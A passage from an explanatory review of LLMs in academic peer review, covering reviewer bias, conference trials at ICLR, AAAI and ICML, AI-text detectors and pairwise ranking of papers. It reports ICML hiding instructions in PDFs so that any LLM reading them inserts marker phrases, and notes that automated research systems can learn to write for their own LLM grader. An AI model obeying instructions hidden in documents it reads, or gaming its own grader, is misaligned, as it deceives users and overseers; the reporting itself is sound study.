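| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favored the highly ranked universities, though most comparisons ended in a tie. Gemini rated the same paper differently in almost a third of the comparisons, and about three quarters of those differences favored the more prestigious university.

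For models that gave access to the underlying probabilities, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also examined those probabilities. Before such a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible one, and an average weighted by these probabilities can show a preference that the written whole number doesn't. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favored the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. The researchers suggest that training has kept the bias out of the models' written ratings without removing it. Rounding could explain the result just as well, since a small preference will seldom change a whole number. The percentages also don't measure the size of the preference, because a difference of 0.01 points counts as much as a difference of two.

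For borderline papers, a small preference can still change the decision. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. Ye and colleagues found an effect of similar size with GPT-4o. Replacing the real affiliations or authors of 500 papers with famous ones raised the share of papers with a favorable rating from 36.8% to about 41%.

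Most models gave higher ratings to a senior researcher than to an undergraduate, and all favored an author with 100 publications at leading venues over one with none. Some models favored men's names and others women's.

A venue can largely prevent this kind of bias by removing the names before the model reads the paper, if the model can't look the paper up online.

### Papers written by a language model

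A paper's style is harder to remove than its authors' names. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference at which LLMs wrote, revised and reviewed papers. The simulation started with 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics. For each one, a system built on DeepSeek models took the paper's keywords, searched the literature, picked an idea and wrote a new paper. The system predicted its experimental results because running the experiments would have taken too long.

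One of the same models, DeepSeek-R1, also played the reviewers, the authors answering them and the area chair. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. On 100 real ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had accepted, its decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time.

The simulated committee accepted 78% of the LLM-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores differed by only 0.28 points (6.21 and 5.94), but many papers were close to the cut-off, so this small difference changed a lot of verdicts.

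An LLM then revised the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total. The first revision raised the average score by 0.30 points for LLM-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. Part of this increase would probably have occurred without revision, because only low-scoring papers went through this round. The committee had accepted every LLM-written paper after two revisions, but was still rejecting 5% of the human-written ones after five.

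To check whether the LLM-written papers were simply better, Li and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers on the same topics without knowing who had written them. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the LLM-written one in ten, with three ties. The sample is too small to show that the human-written papers were better, but the LLM reviewer had preferred the LLM-written paper in all 15 pairs. The researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the LLM reviewer was most likely to be wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how often it was wrong overall.

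Li and colleagues attribute the difference in scores partly to style. The LLM-written papers were shorter, with a more varied vocabulary and fewer subordinate clauses, and papers with these features tended to get higher scores. The correlations were weak, at most 0.28 in absolute value. They were also calculated across human-written and LLM-written papers together, so they could reflect other differences between the two groups.

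A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the wording and was meant to leave the content alone. An LLM polished the human-written papers paragraph by paragraph. With 40% of the text polished, the average score of a group of papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as high as the cut-off. Part of the increase may have been deserved, since better wording can make a paper clearer and reviewers are supposed to reward clarity. But the increase is about as large as the original gap between human-written and LLM-written papers, so style could plausibly explain much of that gap.

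*LLM-REVal*'s other explanation is that LLM reviewers are biased against papers about problems such as bias, risk and the limits of a method. Human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts got lower scores, while LLM-written ones got higher scores. The papers that the committee kept rejecting were often about such problems. But their real ICLR ratings had averaged about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted only one of them, so the committee was not obviously wrong to reject them.

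LLM reviewers also preferred LLM-written papers when another developer's models had written them. On three of the topics, GPT-4o rated papers written by DeepSeek models 0.18 points higher than the human-written ones, and a Gemini model rated them 0.35 points higher.

### Research systems that grade their own papers

*The AI Scientist* and similar systems write papers and then grade them with an LLM reviewer. The simulation shows that such grades can be misleading, because every LLM-written paper eventually passed even though nobody had run the experiments it described. A system that revises its papers until its own reviewer accepts them may be learning to write in the style its reviewer favors. Using a reviewer from another company would not necessarily help, since GPT-4o and Gemini shared the preference.

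LLM reviewers can still give favorable ratings to manipulated or fabricated papers, as experiments by Ye and colleagues, Teo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues show.

A developer who wants to report such a grade could first test the reviewer on altered versions of the system's own papers. One version would change only the wording, and another would only add a serious error to the analysis. If the new wording raises the rating by as much as the error lowers it, the grade is a poor measure of the research. Even a reviewer that passes this test can't verify the reported results, so someone would still have to rerun the experiments.

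## Trials and observation at conferences

Most of the tests so far used papers that had already been accepted or rejected. At a live conference, an LLM's output can also change what reviewers write and which papers are accepted. ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) have measured such effects by assigning papers or reviewers to groups at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. AAAI gave every paper an LLM review and asked people what they thought of it. Other researchers have searched published reviews for signs of LLM use. This can show how common LLM use is, but reviewers who choose to use an LLM may differ from the rest in other ways.

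### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews of ICLR 2025 submissions but did not judge the submissions. It read each submission and the written parts of the review, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and it was designed to improve the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

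The feedback came from five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted it independently, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. Automated checks then blocked feedback that was unconstructive or only repeated the review. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama models. The system flagged that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question was more precise, but it gave the authors another experiment to consider.

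Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This made 22,467 reviews eligible and left 22,364 as a control group. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the eligible reviews. Most of the others were already good enough not to need it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but needed none. Among all selected reviews, the share revised was at least 22.4%, still more than twice the control group's. Selection for feedback also lengthened the average review by 14 words and the authors' replies by 48 words, or 6%.

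Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the system's suggestions. Zou and Thakkar's summary for the ICLR blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, reports the 89% without mentioning this selection. Most reviewers who received feedback made no substantial changes, so the 89% is not the share of all reviews that the feedback improved.

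ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a slight decrease in the acceptance rate to an increase of about three percentage points. A large effect would have been surprising, because the system was not meant to produce arguments for or against any paper.

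### How AAAI reviewed 22,977 papers in a day

AAAI went further and gave an LLM review to every main-track paper that entered full review for its 2026 conference. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, has already been tested with planted errors. Biswas and colleagues describe how it produced each review. Software first reduced the images in the PDF to a standard resolution and made a text version of the paper, because GPT-5 misread some equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 received both versions and assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in five successive stages, with the results of earlier stages available at each one. It then combined the findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and revised it.

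A second model then looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The organizers also inspected the results for the first 30% of papers before letting the system continue.

The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours for under $1 each, and OpenAI covered the cost by donating computing credits. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the researchers found only one faulty citation, which named the wrong venue for a real paper.

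AAAI told the system to give no scores or recommendations, and the system did not replace any human reviewers. The organizers wanted the reviews to provide additional information while people made the decisions. Leaving out scores and recommendations also kept any skew in the model's verdicts out of the process. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of the papers in a retrospective test on a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

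AAAI's LLM reviews could influence which papers advanced from the first of two review phases, because senior committee members could read them alongside at least two human reviews when making that decision. Every paper received an LLM review, so there was no control group for testing whether these reviews changed any outcomes. The evidence about their value comes from a survey.

### What the AAAI survey can show

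Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about LLM reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for LLM reviews minus the average for human reviews, so positive numbers favor the LLM reviews.

| Quality of the review | Difference |
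|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
| Avoiding overemphasis on minor issues | −0.38 |

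The largest difference was 0.67 points, about two thirds of the step from "neutral" to "agree". Respondents thought the LLM reviews found more errors than human reviews but also contained more errors themselves. The LLM reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the LLM reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

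Only committee members were asked how the LLM reviews compared with what a human would notice. Of these, 49.4% agreed that the LLM review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. The LLM review changed how 13.8% of them evaluated or interpreted the paper. That is enough to matter at a conference of this size, but a changed interpretation doesn't necessarily lead to a different verdict. People may also fail to notice that a review has influenced them.

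The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about LLM reviews, equal to 2.5% of the number of papers. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to respond, and 57.8% of respondents said they had expected the LLM reviews to be useful.

The two sets of questionnaires also came from different mixes of people. Authors supplied 29% of the answers about LLM reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. An author may resent a human reviewer who has just given the paper a low score, whereas the LLM reviews gave no scores. This could have lowered the average rating for human reviews even if they were just as good. Biswas and colleagues analyzed authors and committee members separately and found larger differences among authors. Resentment over rejection can't fully explain the differences, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the LLM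 reviews as more thorough.

The conference clearly labeled the LLM reviews, so respondents knew which ones they were judging. Some may have been pleasantly surprised by a competent machine and others more alert to its mistakes. The survey can't show which reaction was more common. A blind comparison would have removed this problem, but it would have required concealing from authors that a machine had reviewed their work.

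Verma points out that the study includes no information about the human reviewers' own use of AI. Some reviews in the human group may therefore have been partly machine-written.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that ICML tested for human reviewers at its 2026 conference. The conservative policy banned LLMs throughout the review process. The permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

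Authors could require the conservative policy for their papers, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. The researchers randomly moved a tenth of the remaining 16,877 papers to that policy.

| | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

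The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Acceptance rates differed by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points, so the trial rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a small one.

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a standardized scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this difference, so the area chairs may have rated these reviews higher partly because they were longer.

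A second comparison randomly assigned the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either one and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, those under the permissive policy gave scores only 0.002 points higher on average. Their reviews were again a little longer, but area chairs did not rate them higher.

### Why the trial measured a policy

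The researchers randomized the rules on LLM use, and many reviewers broke them, so the near-zero effects don't show that using an LLM leaves a reviewer's judgment unchanged. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported using it in at least one forbidden way. Many of those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limits were.

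A policy's effect on scores is roughly the effect of LLM use multiplied by the difference in LLM use between the groups. If using an LLM raised a reviewer's score by 0.1 points and the permissive policy led an additional 50% of reviewers to use one, the average score would rise by only 0.05 points.

The same reasoning gives a range for the effect of LLM use. In the comparison of reviewers, the policy's true effect could plausibly be from −0.067 to +0.071 points. According to the survey, the share of LLM users differed by 69 percentage points between the policies. Dividing this range by 0.69 gives an effect of use between about −0.10 and +0.10 points, which would be small on a scale from 1 to 6.

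The difference in use may be much smaller. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, on 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. Dividing by that difference, 0.128, widens the range to between −0.52 and +0.55 points, and half a point could easily decide whether a borderline paper gets in.

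Neither measure of use is reliable enough to settle the question. The survey relied on volunteers and excluded people the conference had caught breaking the rules. Pangram can't detect LLM use by a reviewer who used one to understand a proof but wrote the review alone. The calculation also assumes that the policy affects scores only through LLM use, and it averages over very different kinds of use, from asking for better grammar, which is unlikely to change the score, to asking for a verdict, which may well change it.

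The trial is still good evidence for organizers choosing between these two policies. If their reviewers behaved as ICML's did, the choice would make little difference to scores and decisions.

ICML also tried to catch violations by hiding instructions in the PDFs that told any LLM reading them to include two particular phrases in its output. The phrases came from a list of about 170,000, so they were very unlikely to appear together by chance. This method flagged around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. The low rate is compatible with the survey's 22.5%, because the method detects only reviewers who give the PDF to an LLM and keep the planted phrases in their review.

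### Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews

An observational study of ICLR 2024 seems to contradict the ICML trial. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and more acceptances. They ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews. Because GPTZero also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from the years before ChatGPT could have influenced them, they subtracted that share and estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews with AI assistance.

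They then compared flagged and unflagged reviews of the same papers, using 3,357 submissions with at least one flagged and two unflagged reviews. Scores in the flagged reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When a flagged and an unflagged review of a paper gave different scores, the flagged review's score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To study acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one flagged review to a paper with none. Both papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched to one with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. From the possible matches, the researchers chose the paper whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. They found matches for 2,580 papers.

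Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose matched scores averaged between 5 and 6. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true difference for borderline papers could plausibly be from less than one point to about nine.

The comparison within papers rules out the possibility that AI-assisted reviewers had better papers, but the reviewers themselves may still have differed. Someone who is short of time or working outside their specialty may be more likely to use an LLM and also less willing to give a very low score. That person's scores might have been just as high without the LLM. Russo Latona and colleagues also acknowledge that GPTZero can't show whether a reviewer asked the LLM for a verdict or only for better English.

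The acceptance result also comes from comparing matched but different papers, and two papers can have similar abstracts and nearly identical scores while only one has a flaw that worries the area chair. The 4.9-point increase in acceptance seems large, given that raising one of at least three scores by 0.14 points raises the average by less than 0.05. The text of the AI-assisted reviews may have persuaded area chairs as well, or the matched papers may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

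A later analysis, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 showed no preference for LLM-assisted papers after accounting for paper quality. Before that adjustment, they gave scores 0.25 points higher than other reviews to papers written without much LLM help, and 0.63 points higher to LLM-assisted papers. The difference was larger for LLM-assisted papers because these were more common among the weaker submissions, and LLM-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general. LLM reviewers in the *LLM-REVal* simulation did prefer LLM-written papers, but there the LLM made the whole judgment, while the people behind the ICLR reviews may have made their own.

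The ICLR and ICML results can also both be right. A difference of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale equals about 0.08 on ICML's shorter one, which is within both ranges calculated above for the effect of LLM use. The ICML trial could easily have missed an effect that small. Its reviewers also worked two years later, with different models and under explicit limits.

### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

A widely cited estimate that LLMs wrote 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews comes from Pangram, which sells the detector used at ICML. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and flagged some AI involvement, including light editing, in more than half of all reviews.

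As a check, the company ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The detector classified none of them as fully AI-generated and wrongly labeled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. False alarms on ordinary human writing are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

The check can't show how well the detector separates LLM-written reviews from human reviews that an LLM heavily edited, since nobody was using ChatGPT to write or edit reviews in 2022. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often mistook LLM-polished human reviews for machine-written ones. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a person's own judgment in an LLM's words.

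Emi also found that scores rose with the amount of AI involvement in a review, and concluded that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. He argues that the average scores should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to rephrase their opinions. That follows only if lenient and strict reviewers were equally likely to use AI, which nobody has shown.

The 21% is also not an estimate of undisclosed use, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and the analysis doesn't report how many did so.

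### What venues allow

The rules for ICLR 2026 made reviewers responsible for anything an LLM wrote for them. When complaints about LLM-written reviews spread in November 2025, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews area chairs should inspect. Reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

Other venues have set different limits. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed the rules for the 2025 and 2026 review cycles, as published in August 2026, and sorted them into four groups.

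| Rule for reviewers | Examples |
|---|---|
| No LLM use | Computer vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 |
| Help with language only | CHI, *Nature* and the journal *PNAS* |
| Some help with concepts or background as well | NeurIPS 2025 and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviews for language-technology conferences |
| No particular use explicitly banned, but disclosure required | ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language models |

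Venues in the same group can still have different confidentiality rules. CHI forbids reviewers to enter any of a paper's content into an LLM, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is private and secure. Someone who reviews for several venues could therefore break one venue's rules by doing what another allows.

Conferences are also running experiments that could answer questions left open by the earlier trials. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign volunteer reviewers, paper by paper, to work without an LLM, with an open-ended LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from. The conference would supply the LLM and record every exchange, so researchers could see whether a reviewer had asked it to explain a theorem or to find reasons for rejection. The records would not show whether reviewers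 assigned to work without an LLM had used an outside chatbot.

EMNLP, a conference on language technology, is comparing several systems that write complete reviews. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026), the aim is to measure how useful and factually accurate the reviews are. Only authors see these reviews, and only after answering their human reviewers, so an LLM's mistake can't prompt a reviewer to change a score.

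## Attempts to obtain better scores and rankings

AAAI left scores out of its LLM reviews, and a conference that wanted to use LLM scores would need them to rank papers better. Several groups have tried to improve the scores by changing what they ask a model to do or by training models on past reviews. The biggest change is to drop the rating scale and ask the model which of two papers is better.

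### From comparisons to a ranking

Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, to act as an area chair who could select only one of two papers. The model read the text and captions of both, briefly assessed each and chose one. This format rules out ties, and general leniency can't affect the choice because it applies to both papers.

To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assumes that every paper has a quality score, written θ, and that the chance of paper i beating paper j depends only on the difference between their scores:

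P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θi − θj)))

If one paper has a score of 2 and another has a score of 1, the difference is 1, so the higher-scoring paper's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The chance is 88% when the difference is 2 and 50% when the scores are equal.

Software estimates Bradley-Terry scores by finding the set of scores that makes the observed wins and losses most likely. This accounts for the opponents each paper faced, so a paper that wins six of ten comparisons against strong papers gets a higher score than one that wins six of ten against weak papers. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bradley-Terry and simple win counts worked almost equally well when every pair had been compared, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when many pairs were missing.

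Not every pair of papers can be compared at a large conference. The 7,158 papers from ICLR 2024 form about 25.6 million pairs. With 1,000 random comparisons, about three quarters of the papers are never compared, and the ranking is close to random. With 100,000, each paper is compared about 28 times. The ranking is still noisy, because an average paper that should win half its comparisons could easily win from 9 to 19 of the 28. The main results come from 3 million comparisons, or about 838 per paper, which cost an estimated $1,350.

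Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The method can therefore rank a conference's submissions but can't show whether any of them is good enough to publish. The conference has to decide how many to accept. Zhang and colleagues accepted the top 2,235, the number ICLR accepted.

### Citations of the selected papers

The researchers judged the selection by how often other papers had cited the chosen ones.

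| Method of selection | Mean citations per accepted paper |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's comparisons | 20.00 |
| GPT-4o mini's comparisons, with ICLR's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
| ICLR's human committees | 19.36 |
| GPT-4o mini's ratings | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 8.56 |

The comparisons did far better than the ratings, which came from merging three LLM reviews of each paper. Most of the merged ratings were 6 or 7, so large groups of papers tied.

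Some of the advantage could come from the extra computation, since the model judged each paper about 838 times when comparing papers and only a few times when rating them. A fairer test would average hundreds of ratings of each paper. That might break many of the ties, because a paper that usually gets a 7 would rank above one that usually gets a 6. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test. They repeated the comparisons with two other models, and the papers chosen by Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 18.3 citations, while those chosen by Claude 3 Haiku averaged 16.8.

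The system's lead of 0.64 citations per paper over the human committees means little. It amounts to about 1,430 citations across 2,235 papers, and a single highly cited paper could account for all of them.

### Agreement with human committees

Selecting papers by GPT-4o mini's ranking recovered 41% of those that ICLR 2024 had accepted. Zhang and colleagues describe this as roughly on par with the agreement between human committees, because the second committee in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment accepted 48% of the papers that the first had accepted. But the two conferences accepted different shares of papers, so the overlap expected by chance also differs. Picking 2,235 of the 7,158 ICLR papers at random would, on average, recover 31% of the accepted ones.

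Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The ranking and the committees agreed on 63.2% of papers, counting both acceptances and rejections, and chance alone would have produced 57.1%. The agreement was therefore 6.1 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 42.9, which gives a kappa of 0.14. The table gives the same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' results for ICLR 2023 and for the decisions that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

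| Judge compared with the original committee | Accepted papers it also accepted | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's ranking, ICLR 2023 | 42% | 32% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini's ranking, ICLR 2024 | 41% | 31% | 0.14 |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 22% | 0.34 |

The second human committee improved on chance by more than twice as much as the ranking did. The NeurIPS figure slightly overstates agreement because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as rejected by both committees. Without those papers, kappa is 0.31, still about double the ranking's.

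The ranking's scores also correlated only weakly with the average human ratings, at 0.27 for ICLR 2023 and 0.24 for ICLR 2024. In the study by Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's ordinary ratings of nearly the same ICLR 2024 papers had a correlation of up to 0.42. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a newer and stronger model, so this doesn't show that ratings are better than comparisons, but it suggests that using a better model can matter more than finding a better way to ask for judgments.

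Zhang and colleagues reply that a useful alternative to peer review should agree with it only partly. Their citation results give this some support. The ranking and the committees accepted 918 of the same papers, and each accepted 1,317 that the other rejected. Given the overall averages, the papers that only the ranking accepted must have had about one more citation each than those that only the committees accepted, even without the publicity that acceptance brings.

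### What the ranking favored

The case for the ranking therefore rests on citations, and it had several preferences that could affect them. One was for applied research.

| Research area, ICLR 2024 | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomy | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimization | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

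The results for ICLR 2023 were similar. The committees accepted 43% of learning theory papers, while 10% ranked high enough to be accepted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini was trained on more practical writing than theory, or that it couldn't follow the mathematics, but they tested neither explanation. Comparing papers instead of rating them evidently doesn't remove this kind of bias, because each paper is compared with randomly chosen papers, which usually come from other areas.

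The papers that the ranking put in the top tier were also on more crowded topics than the papers the committees chose. The researchers used software that turns each abstract into a list of numbers, then measured the distance to the most similar abstract at the same conference. This distance was shorter for the ranking's top-tier papers at all five conferences tested, although the difference was not statistically significant at two of them. The distance measures how novel a paper's topic is but not how novel its idea is, because a paper that solves a popular problem in an original way can still be similar to many others.

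A few institutions also did better under the ranking. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of the papers selected for ICLR 2024 orals using the ranking, compared with 26.7% of those the committees selected, a difference of about nine papers out of 86. For the top tier of ICLR 2023, the shares were 43.8% and 27.0%. The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations, so the model may have been responding to something associated with prestige, such as polished writing or expensive experiments.

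The ranking's biases may partly explain why it did well on citations, because a paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers and one from a famous institution gets more attention. Matching ICLR's mix of research areas lowered the ranking's average citation count by only about one, but that adjustment did not account for differences in topic within each area or differences between institutions. The study appeared in 2025, so the ICLR 2024 papers had had little time to gather citations, which favors subjects that were already popular.

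Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that citations depend on reputation, visibility and research trends as well as quality. To better test whether the ranking finds good papers that committees miss, a panel of experts could reread some of the 2,634 papers on which the two differed, without knowing which one had selected each paper.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

*The AI Scientist* (2024) kept ratings and tried to improve how they are produced. The project needed an inexpensive way to tell whether a new version of its system wrote better papers. It tried three methods: self-reflection, in which the model rereads and corrects its own review; adding an example review to the prompt; and ensembling, which merges several independent reviews of the same paper. With all three, GPT-4o's verdicts matched 70% of the decisions on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. *The AI Scientist* reports that self-reflection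 and the example improved accuracy, while merging five reviews did not affect it.

The version published in *Nature* in March 2026 uses OpenAI's o4-mini, and its developers reached the opposite conclusion about what helps. The table shows some of the setups they tested, from the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

| Setup with o4-mini | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
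|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.72 | 45% | 15% |
| One round of self-reflection | 0.72 | 47% | 16% |
| One example review | 0.73 | 47% | 15% |
| Five merged reviews | 0.77 | 42% | 9% |
| Told to accept when unsure | 0.56 | 88% | 0% |
| Told to reject when unsure | 0.73 | 18% | 41% |

The developers chose five merged reviews because only that setup improved every measure. But each balanced accuracy has a margin of error of 0.10 to 0.13, so the gain from 0.72 to 0.77 could be due to chance, and the reversal since 2024 might be too. A setup chosen as the best of several noisy results usually does worse in the next test. This setup had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and 0.66 on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training.

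The instruction to reject when unsure had a much clearer effect. It cut the share of rejected papers that o4-mini accepted from 45% to 18%, but it also made the model reject far more of the accepted papers. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction worked like a stricter cut-off.

The choice of model mattered just as much. With the basic prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o accepted only 3%. GPT-4o also rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

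*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes the final reviewer as comparable with humans because its balanced accuracy of 0.66 on the 2025 papers equals that of the second NeurIPS committee. However, the reviewer and the committee make opposite kinds of errors.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, five merged reviews, 2025 papers | 83% | 48% |
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% |

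If a conference accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, a reviewer with o4-mini's sensitivity and specificity would accept 62% of them and agree with the committees' decisions on 59%. A reviewer with the second human committee's sensitivity and specificity would accept 27% and agree on 72%.

The automated reviewer's higher F1 score, 0.67 compared with 0.49 for the human committee, is no better evidence. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample were accepted, so a rule that accepts every paper would score 0.61 on that sample, compared with 0.42 on the NeurIPS sample. The automated reviewer scored about 0.06 higher than this rule on the 2025 sample, and the human committee scored about 0.07 higher on the NeurIPS sample.

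The reviewer may still be useful for its original purpose of comparing versions of a paper-writing system, since a constant leniency affects every version equally. It is less clear how well it judges individual papers. With its usual prompt, it judged three AI-written workshop submissions to be below the standard of a leading conference. After the developers adapted the prompt to a workshop, it passed one of them, the same paper that human reviewers had rated highly enough for acceptance. Three papers are too few to rule out luck. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version, the reviewer rejected all seven papers the system had written. The testers found its reviews of human-written papers well structured but too shallow for academic use.

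A bad reviewer does more harm when a system uses its reviews to revise papers. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which presents one such system, therefore compared its reviewer's scores with those of human reviewers on 650 ICLR papers before using the reviewer to guide revisions.

### Models trained to review

Another approach is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task. CycleReviewer is a fine-tuned model that forms half of a system for writing and revising papers. DeepReview was built only for reviewing and combines structured analysis with a literature search. Idahl and Ahmadi's OpenReviewer specializes in critical reviews, to counter the tendency of general chat models to praise papers.

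Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, compared the first two with other systems on ICLR 2025 papers. They also trained their own model to compare papers. They started with a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trained it on worked examples of comparisons, and then rewarded it whenever it picked the paper in a pair with the higher average human rating. They used only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 1.5 points, because smaller differences would have been mostly noise.

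| System | Method | AUROC | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist*'s reviewer, with a GPT model | Rates papers, no special training | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| CycleReviewer-8B | Rates papers, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| DeepReview-14B | Rates papers, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, with a GPT model | Compares papers, no special training | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
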